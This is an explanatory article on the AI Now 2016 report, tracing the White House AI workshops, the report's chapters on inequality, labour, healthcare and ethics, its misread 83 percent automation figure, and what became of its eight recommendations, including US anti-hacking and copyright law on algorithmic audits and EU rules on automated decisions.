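# The AI Now 2016 Report on the Near-Term Social and Economic Effects of AI

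## What was the AI Now 2016 report, and how did it come about?

The AI Now Report is a 25-page policy paper on the likely effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the following ten years. It is dated 22 September 2016 and subtitled *The Social and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Near-Term*. It covers four themes (social inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics) and makes eight recommendations. The report grew out of a symposium, also called AI Now, that the White House and New York University (NYU) held in New York on 7 July 2016. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and NYU and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired the symposium, and in November 2017 they gave the same name to a research institute.

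### What the terms meant in 2016

In 2016 "AI" mostly meant machine learning, in which software derives a rule from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House's own AI report, published that October, explains the process with the example of a company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. The company gathers past log-in attempts, labels each one as fraudulent or not, and puts some aside as a test set. It then chooses a model, a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. It also chooses an objective function, a score that is higher when the model's answers match the labels and when the rule is simple. Training adjusts the parameters to raise that score. Finally, the company runs the model on the test set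 to check whether the rule works for log-ins not used in training.

The method had improved quickly. In a well-known image recognition contest where people make errors about 5 percent of the time, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015. But in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, each system still did one kind of job. The Council called this narrow AI, as opposed to general AI, a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across all mental tasks. The Council also noted that engineers usually couldn't give a simple explanation of why a trained model worked, a difficulty that runs through the whole AI Now debate. They could inspect every number in the model, but there were too many to interpret.

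Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or steer decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or parole. Some American judges already consulted a commercial risk score in bail and sentencing hearings, and in May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published evidence that the scores were racially biased.

The symposium's organisers used "near term" to mean the next five to ten years. This distinguished their subject from long-term AI risk, the danger that future systems more capable than people will escape human control or cause a catastrophe. In the usual scenario, a sufficiently intelligent machine designs a better one, and the process repeats until it produces a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. The Council thought this prospect should have little effect on current policy.

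### The White House workshops

The symposium was the last in a series. On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten, Deputy US Chief Technology Officer, announced that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would co-host four public workshops on AI. Felten's text, which appears in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), gives the reasons. AI was still confined to narrow tasks, but its influence was growing, and the government wanted a public discussion to feed into a report later that year. Felten also announced a new subcommittee to follow the technology and coordinate federal work on it. The October report from the National Science and Technology Council lists the workshops that took place:

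| Date (2016) | City | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
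| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, NYU |

That makes five events, though the AI Now Institute still gives the number as four on its page about the symposium. The extra one, at Stanford, was not part of the original plan for four that Felten announced in May. Stanford and OSTP held it during the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, a US government event on the Stanford campus, and more than 300 people heard 15 speakers, according to Stanford News (2016). The University of Washington's account of the Seattle meeting, Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), also describes it as the first of four, and on the day of the New York event GeekWire named only Seattle, Washington and Pittsburgh as earlier events. But five took place, and Felten and Lyons (2016), the two White House officials closest to the series, gave that number in September.

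The workshops drew more than 2,000 people in person, by the Council's count, and over 3,500 more watched the Washington meeting online. OSTP also asked the public for written comments and received 161. The Council also says that government staff attended separate meetings that the co-hosts organised alongside each public workshop.

### The symposium of 7 July

The expert meeting in New York seems to have been one of these. About 100 specialists spent the day in a closed workshop, for which the organisers had sent out primers on each of the four themes. A free public programme followed in the evening at NYU's Skirball Center. It was scheduled for 5:30 to 8, and the public tickets had sold out by the day before, according to a message preserved in Data & Society's *Artificial Intelligence Now* (2016). The plan had changed slightly since May, when Robohub's notice of the event listed financial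 markets as a fifth theme.

Crawford told the audience that the four themes were "the structural issues of the present". As quoted in NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), she then asked who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they work and who would face the risks.

Latanya Sweeney, who directed Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, gave the most concrete example. A reporter had searched for Sweeney's name on Google and found it beside an advertisement offering arrest records, although Sweeney had never been arrested. Sweeney then ran a study and found that such advertisements appeared significantly more often with names associated with Black people. According to Inverse's *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America*, the explanation given that evening was that Google's software favoured advertisements people had clicked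 on before. People clicked on these more often when the name was associated with Black people, so the software showed them with those names even more often, without anyone having to write a racist rule. Sweeney said she had raised the problem with Google and the company chose not to change its system. Neither GeekWire nor Inverse printed a reply from Google.

Sweeney argued that elected officials should set the norms and that algorithms should be open to inspection, perhaps with something like the consumer testing that physical products get. Nicole Wong, Felten's predecessor at the White House, spoke of a "growing asymmetry in power" between those who use big data and those it affects. Alicia Glen, a deputy mayor of New York, thought AI could promote equity but could also discriminate, whether or not anyone intended it to.

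Government speakers were frank about their own shortcomings. Roy Austin of the White House Domestic Policy Council pointed out that the national hate crime data for 2014 contained a single incident for all of Alabama. Fast Forward Labs, a machine-learning company that sent three people, recorded the figure in its notes, *What We Liked at AINow* (2016). Austin argued that agencies had to fix how they collected data before they could expect much from analysing it. He also asked who would have access to police data, and for how long.

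Henry Siu of the University of British Columbia said that routine occupations were the most exposed to automation and that the jobs already lost in them were not coming back. David Edelman, a White House adviser on technology policy, expected the change to be gradual and "less exotic than we envisioned". Both recommended that people learn new skills throughout their lives. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, also spoke and was more worried about having too little AI than too much.

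The discussion of healthcare came closer to an argument. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described a project with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to train a program on a million eye scans to spot early signs of disease. He added that an independent panel reviewed the company's British work, which also fell under stricter privacy law than America's. Sweeney replied, with some sarcasm by GeekWire's account, that DeepMind could move faster in the United States, where "you just get the data". Lucy Suchman, who studies human-machine interaction at Lancaster University, doubted that a robot could care for old people at all, and suggested better living arrangements and better pay for carers instead.

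The researchers who build AI talked about different topics. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (machine learning with many layers of simple connected units), said the next frontier was unsupervised learning, or learning from data that nobody has labelled. Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab urged designers to accept that machine intelligence is odd and to pair it with human skills rather than imitate people. These remarks usefully correct the press reports, which describe the evening as almost entirely about policy and bias.

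### Who wrote the report, and who paid

Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research and a senior research fellow at NYU's Information Law Institute, which hosted the event for the university. Whittaker had founded Google's Open Research group. They wrote the report with a research team of Solon Barocas, Madeleine Clare Elish, Kadija Ferryman and Aaron Plasek.

The announcement on Robohub lists Google Open Research and Microsoft Research as the event's supporters, but doesn't give sums or separate money from staff time. Google and Microsoft also employed the event's two chairs, Whittaker and Crawford respectively, and Whittaker had founded Google Open Research. Microsoft openly acknowledged its connection, writing in its *Recap* (2016) that Crawford had come to "represent Microsoft".

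The companies' backing is a fair reason for caution, since both built and sold the kind of system under discussion. Some evidence suggests that it did not prevent criticism. Sweeney criticised Google by name from the stage, and the report recommends changing US law so that outsiders can test companies' systems without legal risk, which a company afraid of scrutiny would be unlikely to want. Neither fact shows whether the authors left anything out or softened it.

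The report is its authors' summary of a discussion, and they alone are responsible for its proposals. According to its disclaimer, the recommendations do not represent the views of the people who attended, the hosts or the sponsors. The report is therefore not the agreed position of the 100 experts. Although the White House was one of the hosts, it is also not a government report, and no agency had a duty to act on it.

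Two days after publication, Boing Boing recommended the report as "25 crisp (if slightly wonky) pages" but wrongly credited it to the National Economic Council, which had only co-hosted the symposium. The notice consisted mostly of long extracts from the recommendations and did not check the claims behind them.

### The government's own report, and the institute

The Council published the government's conclusions in a report on 12 October 2016. The report drew on all five workshops and clearly overlapped with AI Now. The Council wrote that justice, fairness and accountability were a common theme at the workshops in Seattle, Washington, D.C., and New York. Speakers there asked for more openness when public bodies use AI. One compared an algorithm to a government agency, saying that lawmakers delegate power to an agency because of its expertise but limit that power through due process and oversight,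 and that no comparable theory existed for machines. AI experts at the same meetings warned that advanced systems are hard to explain or predict, even for the people who build them.

To show how bias can arise without intent, the Council used an example from the researcher Moritz Hardt. Suppose a website trains a model to detect false names, and the model may learn that a first name nobody else has is probably invented. That rule works well for most people but fails for members of a small ethnic group with its own first names, simply because the group is small, even when the data represents the population accurately. The Council recommended that federal agencies take extra care to check the efficacy and fairness of any AI they use for consequential decisions about individuals.

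It cited Furman's speech from the New York meeting when discussing research funding and again when discussing automation. It described the economic questions as too large to settle in the same document and called for a follow-up report on AI and the US job market by the end of the year. The White House published the follow-up in December 2016 as *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*.

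The Obama administration left office a month later, and its series of workshops had no successor. AI Now continued without the White House. Wright (2017), in *AI Now Initiative Symposium on July 10th, 2017*, announced a second symposium at the MIT Media Lab under the name "AI Now Initiative". A second report followed on 18 October, and the AI Now Institute (2017) presented it as the work of an interdisciplinary research centre at NYU. The author page of *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) still lists Whittaker's affiliations as Google Open Research, NYU and AI Now, and Crawford's as Microsoft Research, NYU and AI Now. Whittaker and Crawford founded the institute, which formally opened on 15 November 2017.

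## What did the report argue about inequality, work, healthcare and ethics?

Crawford, Whittaker and their team chose labour and healthcare as concrete cases because employers and hospitals already used AI. They chose inequality and ethics because these issues come up wherever people use AI, including in courts, banks and hospitals. The chapters therefore overlap, and ideas from the inequality chapter recur in the other three.

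### Inequality

The inequality chapter distinguishes two kinds of bias. One is faulty measurement, where the data are inaccurate because someone collected them badly or left people out. Roy Austin mentioned at the symposium that only one hate crime was recorded for all of Alabama, which is probably an example. The other is structural bias, where the data accurately record an unequal world. The report gives the hypothetical case of an industry that has always promoted men ahead of women. Even if the industry's personnel files contain no errors, a program trained on them to identify good managers will learn to prefer men, and counting past promotions more carefully would not remove that preference.

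A company can fix faulty measurement by gathering better data. But to correct structural bias, someone has to decide how far the program should depart from the record, for instance by ignoring past promotions or giving women's applications extra weight. People will disagree about this because it is a political decision.

The chapter next argues that ownership of AI is concentrated because building a system takes large amounts of data and computing power, which few organisations have. Those organisations can build better products, which attract more users, who supply more data, so an early lead tends to grow. Skilled people also go where the data and computing power are. *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Katz, 2017) listed 11 academics whom Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Uber and Twitter had recruited to run AI laboratories. One was Yann LeCun, who spoke at the symposium.

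Better prediction could itself make people less equal, for example in insurance. Insurance pools risk, with everyone paying a similar amount because nobody knows who will need the money. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 people will each cost an insurer $10,000 a year and the other 90 will each cost $1,000, for a total of $190,000. If nobody can tell the groups apart, each person pays $1,900. If a program can tell them apart, the total cost and everyone's health stay the same, but the 90 now pay $1,000 each, saving $900, while the 10 pay $10,000 each, which is $8,100 more than before.

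This can happen even if no insurer wants it. If a rival uses the program to find 45 of the cheap customers and offers them a lower price, the original insurer is left with 55 people who cost $145,000, and must charge about $2,640 each. That gives the remaining cheap customers more reason to leave. Pricing by risk has some merit because it rewards people for driving carefully or giving up smoking, but the case for it is much weaker when the risk comes from an inherited illness. By 2016 the Affordable Care Act already barred American insurers from charging individuals more for health cover because they were ill, so the argument applied more directly to life and car insurance.

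Katz, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, objected to the vocabulary of "bias" and "algorithmic accountability" because people, not algorithms, act in the world. Katz gave the example of sentencing software, whose critics asked whether its risk scores were biased against African Americans. Katz thought that asking this meant assuming the system was otherwise sound. It also left out the incentives that make prisons grow and the housing, immigration and welfare policies that bring some groups under heavier policing, which an unbiased score would not change. Katz also discussed a 2016 paper by Crawford and Mike Ananny, which proposed studying the relations between a system and the people who run it or live with it. Katz thought this was still too narrow if it left out the institutions that make such systems possible.

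The idea of structural bias answers part of the objection. It blames the industry that passed over women, and it means engineers can't fix the problem just by cleaning the data. But it still treats injustice as something a program gets from its data, so it keeps attention on the program and gives no reason to ask whether a court should be scoring defendants at all. The chapter's arguments about ownership and insurance come closer to Katz's concern, because both are about power and neither depends on a biased dataset. Katz's view also has a drawback. A defendant with a hearing next week has a real interest in an accurate score, however the prison system came to be the way it is.

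### Work

The AI Now 2016 Report argued that public discussion of AI and work was too narrow because it was mostly about how many jobs machines would take. The report also considered what the remaining jobs would be like.

Some of those jobs are hard to see, because users see only the software and not the people who label, clean and check its data. Katz gives the example of Google's "Show and Tell", a program that writes captions for photographs. It learned from hundreds of thousands of images that already had captions, many of them written by workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Google then paid other Mechanical Turk workers to score the program's own captions.

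Algorithmic management is the use of software to schedule, direct, pay or assess workers. The report's main example is Uber, whose app offers a driver each trip, sets the fare and collects passengers' ratings. A driver with low ratings can lose access to the app. Drivers see one request at a time and lack the company's view of the whole market. Uber also treated its drivers as independent contractors, so they had few of an employee's protections against this kind of management.

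In its December 2016 report on automation, the White House estimated that self-driving vehicles threatened or would substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million American driving jobs, including at least 90 percent of the roughly 364,000 held by self-employed drivers on services such as Uber. It added that this might take years or decades. Drivers on those services, however, already worked under algorithmic management.

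### The 83 percent figure

The labour chapter contains one alarming forecast. It credits Jason Furman with finding that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would face pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of jobs paying $20 to $40, although neither figure is actually a share of jobs.

Both go back to *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated how easily computers could take over 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, first labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. They then described every occupation with nine measures from a US Department of Labor database, covering abilities that computers lacked, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They trained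 a statistical model on the 70 labelled cases to give any occupation a score, f, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−f) converts into a probability. A score of zero means even odds, and higher scores mean a probability closer to 1.

By this method, 47 percent of American employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7, which Frey and Osborne called high risk. When they trained the model on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the rest, it scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The test compared the model with the researchers' own labels, so it showed that their judgements were consistent, but nobody could yet know whether they were right. Frey and Osborne also left out wages, regulation and public resistance, and wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated".

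In February 2016 the Council of Economic Advisers (2016) sorted these occupations into three bands by hourly wage and took the median probability in each band. The results were 0.83 for occupations paying under $20, 0.31 for $20 to $40 and 0.04 for those above $40. The median of 0.83 means only that at least half of the low-wage occupations were above the high-risk line. For example, if five low-wage occupations had probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.83, 0.9 and 0.95 (again invented), the median would be 0.83 and three of the five, or 60 percent, would be above the line. The Council also doesn't mention weighting occupations by size, so a trade with a few thousand workers may have counted as much as all the country's cashiers.

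Many others misread the number. On the day it came out, the Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) reported an 83 percent chance that robots would take low-wage workers' jobs. The White House report that December also referred to "83 percent of jobs", above a chart whose title described a share but whose axis was labelled as a median probability. Furman's (2016) slides, *Is This Time Different?*, had labelled the number correctly eight days earlier. A year later, Furman (2017), in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation*, changed the wording to "83 percent of occupations", which is also wrong. Crawford and Whittaker repeated a mistake that the government's own economists made, but it still gave their readers a firmer forecast than the evidence allowed.

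Researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made a far lower competing estimate. They put only 9 percent of jobs at risk, because machines take over tasks and most occupations mix tasks of several kinds. They agreed that the least educated would suffer most. Among American workers, 44 percent of those without a high school degree held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree or more. AI Now soon took a similar view of the total. Campolo and colleagues wrote in 2017 that few jobs would be completely automated in the near term, although machines could do about a third of most workers' tasks, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Automation & AI have potential to both increase productivity*.

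### Furman's worry, and the later evidence

Furman's speech at the symposium differed in tone from the chapter that cited it. In the extract printed by DeLong (2016), in *Must-Read*, Furman said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of AI". He later said much the same to reporters, according to GeekWire. He was worried because growth in US productivity, the amount produced per hour of work, had fallen from 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 to 1.0 percent in the decade after 2005, and wages would rise slowly unless productivity grew faster.

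In the same speech, Furman also warned that automation could widen inequality and push some people out of work, as the Washington Examiner reported that afternoon in *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016). Furman explained why in a 2017 chapter. Between 1975 and 2016, the pay of Americans with only a high school degree fell from over 70 percent of college graduates' pay to just over 50 percent. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who had or wanted a job fell from 98 percent in the 1950s to 89 percent. Furman argued that most people might keep their jobs only because they would accept lower wages. Furman proposed training, help with finding work, a higher minimum wage and stronger unions, rather than replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, an unconditional cash payment to everyone. Furman and AI Now agreed about the danger of inequality and differed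 mainly in that Furman had little to say about who controls the software.

The forecast that low-paid workers would be affected first has not held up well. Frey and Osborne thought creative and social intelligence would protect a job, so that a dishwasher, for example, would be easier to replace than a public relations specialist. Language models now draft text and write software, which has made many office tasks easier to automate than washing dishes. By 2024, in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, the government's economists were looking at which tasks AI affects and how demanding those tasks are. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the Council's modelling describes food industry jobs as safe because AI does little of that work, but puts nearly half of office and administrative workers at risk of substitution, which is consistent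 with Frey and Osborne's forecast for clerks.

Data on actual employment suggest the same. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at the AI company Anthropic, measured exposure by what people used its model for. The most exposed workers were better paid and better educated than the rest, while cooks and dishwashers had almost no exposure. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the exposed group. Age and experience seem to have mattered more so far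 than a wage below $20, though self-driving vehicles or better robots could still change that.

### Healthcare

The healthcare chapter begins by noting that medical records and clinical trials cover some groups much better than others. People who seldom see a doctor, for example, leave few records. A program trained on such data may work well for the groups the data covers well and badly for the rest. This is another example of faulty measurement, and structural bias contributes to it, since poverty is one reason people don't see doctors.

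The obvious remedy for thin data is to collect more, but this conflicts with protecting privacy. At the symposium, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind spoke about the safeguards on the company's work in Britain. A year later, Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test a kidney app. Strict law led to a public ruling but did not prevent the transfer.

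The report also warned that technology can move the work of care onto patients. A hospital may save a nurse's time by sending someone home with a monitor and an app. The patient, or more often a relative, has to take the readings, notice when something is wrong and decide whether to call. People with time, money and a good internet connection may welcome this, but an old person who lives alone may get less care while the hospital still records a saving.

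The remaining question was how to certify that a medical AI system is competent. Doctors pass examinations and hold licences, but in 2016 there was no settled equivalent for software that learns from data. One good answer has since come from the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two screening methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, a program scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the scans with the highest scores. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and are often ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's aim of showing that the AI method was no worse.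 An earlier analysis found that it also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

This is much stronger evidence than a high score on old images, because the trial measured what happened to patients when doctors used the system. It shows that the report's question can be answered, but the trial took years and tested only one program, with one make of scanner, in one country. It also didn't record the women's race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the program works equally well for everyone.

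### Ethics

Apart from a passage on superintelligence, the ethics chapter deals with systems already in use. One of its main concerns is that people turn social problems into technical ones. A court that buys a more accurate risk score has already accepted that predicted risk should affect how long someone stays in jail. Better engineering can improve the prediction, but it can't settle whether to punish people for what they may do. Katz raised a similar objection a year later.

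The government was more hopeful about technical work. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that AI specialists needed ethical training but also needed technical tools to put good intentions into practice. It treated fairness and safety as related tasks in which engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and produce evidence that they have done so. This approach suits the website that mistakes rare first names for false ones, since nobody wanted that result. It fits the promotion example less well, because the program does what its designers asked and finds people like those the company promoted before.

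AI also makes new kinds of error. Institutions have long experience of human mistakes and have built checks for them, such as second opinions and appeals, but a program can fail where no person would. Katz doubted that any number of labelled pictures would prepare a captioning program for the photograph of Ruby Bridges, a six-year-old African American girl under guard on her first day at a newly desegregated school. A program might list the people and the steps correctly and miss what the picture is about. People may also disagree about how good a caption is. The Mechanical Turk workers who scored Google's captions agreed only 65 percent of the time, and the developers averaged their scores, which hid any disagreement that came from the workers' different backgrounds. Errors also spread further than before, because a company can sell the same program to many courts or hospitals.

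People can't contest some decisions because they are never told about them. A bank that refuses a loan usually sends a letter, which the applicant can dispute. But if software ranks job applications and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the person ranked 51st hears nothing and may never learn that a program was involved. Latanya Sweeney learned of the arrest-record advertisements only by chance.

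The difficulty of explaining trained models makes this worse, but it can also become an excuse. Katz called the easy acceptance of opaque systems "a gift to systems of power" because if a program is considered better than people and nobody can understand it, nobody has to answer for it. But a court or a hospital can still record the input data, the score and which official acted on it, even if no one can interpret the model's millions of parameters. A person who wants to appeal needs at least that record as evidence.

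## What did the report recommend, and what has happened since?

Crawford and Whittaker's eight recommendations address problems raised in the report's four chapters. Governments and professional bodies have since taken several of the recommended steps, but the report may not have caused this, since many people were proposing similar measures in 2016 and some had started earlier. Even the White House follow-up report on automation credits the administration's 2016 AI initiative as a whole rather than AI Now.

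| Recommendation | Problem it answers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Widen access to data, computing power and training | A few companies own most of what AI development needs | US pilot scheme since 2024, partly reliant on companies |
| Update fair labour rules for algorithmic management, and study other ways to distribute income | Labour rules assume a human manager and a clear employer | EU deadline passed on 2 December 2026; scattered US state laws |
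| Research ways to measure errors, notify people, give redress and perhaps allow an opt-out | People can't challenge decisions they don't know about | EU rights since 2018; some newer EU rules delayed; Colorado and California rules start on 1 January 2027 |
| Clarify that two US computer laws don't restrict research into fairness | Outside auditors risk prosecution or lawsuits | Criminal risk much lower; civil risk remains; no copyright exemption |
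| Develop methods for assessing social and economic effects, and help agencies use them | Nobody had an agreed method | Required in Canada's federal government; dropped in Colorado |
| Design systems together with the communities they affect | Designers rarely live with the results | Mostly voluntary |
| Diversify AI developers and the disciplines involved | A narrow group builds systems for everyone | Women about a fifth of AI professionals in a 2024 estimate |
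| Update codes of ethics and teach ethics to computer science students | Older codes didn't anticipate AI | Main computing code revised in 2018 |

Most of these recommendations are for research, clarification or cooperation. None is for a government to ban a use of AI or create a regulator, and the report recommends only investigating how opting out might work. This made the list easy to support, including for technology companies, but success is hard to judge because a single research grant could count as progress. The recommendation about the two American laws is much easier to check.

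### Legal room for outside audits

Researchers have long tested for discrimination by sending employers applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with typically white names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. An algorithmic audit of a hiring website can work the same way, with the auditor creating profiles that are alike except for race or gender and comparing how the site ranks them, though websites' terms of service often forbid false profiles.

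That could make the audit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal anti-hacking law. The Act applies to anyone who obtains information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. If breaking a website's terms ends a visitor's authorisation, an auditor with a false profile is in the same legal position as a hacker. Separately, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a technical lock, such as a password system, that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is usually copyrighted, so a researcher could break this law by bypassing a lock to study it, even without copying anything.

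Christian Sandvig, three other academics and a journalism group challenged the anti-hacking law in June 2016. The ACLU, which brought the suit, explains in *Sandvig v. Barr* that the law deterred researchers and journalists from testing for discrimination online. The AI Now report cites the case, which was already almost three months old, so on this point the report was supporting an effort that others had begun.

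The final opinion in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes what two of the plaintiffs, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to do. They would post invented jobs on hiring sites, create profiles for invented job seekers, and test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked the job seekers. They had named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as possible targets. Each false profile would state that it was false, to avoid misleading real employers and applicants. The government argued that Wilson and Mislove had no concrete plans, but Judge John Bates noted that they already had funding and ethics approval.

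On 27 March 2020 Bates ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. Since the planned audits were not criminal, Bates dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the Constitution protected them. The researchers got most of what they wanted, but the ruling doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) points out. It also left open the possibility of civil liability, according to Engadget's *Court finds algorithm bias studies don't violate US anti-hacking law* (2020).

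The Supreme Court interpreted the Act for the first time on 3 June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled against the government by six votes to three, as Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) reports. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021) describes the test as "gates-up-or-down". The test is whether a person may enter that part of the system at all, regardless of motive.

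Anyone can open an account on most hiring sites, so an auditor's access is usually authorized. But the Court did not decide whether contract terms, as well as technical barriers, can make access unauthorized. The digital rights group EFF read the rest of the opinion as a sign that cleverly drafted terms of service would not easily create criminal liability.

The Justice Department changed its charging policy on 19 May 2022. Creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough for federal charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. The better-known part of the policy protects good-faith security research but defines this as work on security flaws, so a researcher who gets past a technical barrier to look for racial bias can't clearly rely on it. The policy also does not affect civil suits,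 as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* explains, or state anti-hacking laws, some of which EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) describes as even broader than the federal law.

Researchers have had less success with the copyright law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt activities from the ban on bypassing digital locks. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to study biased and otherwise harmful output from generative AI. More than 350 researchers and professionals had signed an open letter about their legal fears, and the Hacking Policy Council (2024) cited it as evidence that the law was holding research back. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, supported an exemption.

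The Librarian refused. In the Federal Register (2024), the Librarian accepted that the research is important but attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms rather than to copyright law. An earlier case gives this explanation some support. In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, which it could do without a court's permission.

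The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the refusal as a partial victory because the reasoning suggests that common ways of testing AI don't break the copyright law. That is less secure than an exemption, though, and the Commerce Department's agency thought that some prompts might count as bypassing a lock. A new round has begun, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The next three-year exemptions will start in October 2027.

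The EU has dealt more directly with the platforms' control over data. Its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms, including LinkedIn, to study certain risks to the public. AI Now had asked only for changes to American laws that hindered researchers.

### Notice, correction and opting out

The report cited articles on automated decision-making from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. The EU had adopted the regulation in April 2016, so it had already legislated for much of what AI Now wanted Americans to research. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents, but that person can then ask for human intervention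 and contest the result. Other articles require organisations to disclose these decisions, give meaningful information about the logic involved, and correct inaccurate data.

The word "solely" left a gap, because a company might avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In February 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to a usable explanation of how a company processed their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

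In the United States, OSTP published its nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. It proposed that people should know when an automated system is in use, get an explanation of the outcome and, where appropriate, be able to opt out and deal with a person instead. In March 2024 the White House budget office turned parts of it into requirements for federal agencies, including notice, appeals and an opt-out, with exceptions. The Trump administration replaced those requirements in April 2025, keeping appeals for high-impact uses but dropping the opt-out.

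The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and lending. Organisations that use these systems to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Act also goes further than AI Now's 2016 recommendations by banning some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

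Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original covered important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Its start date was moved from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI then sued, and a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement, according to LawFuel. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

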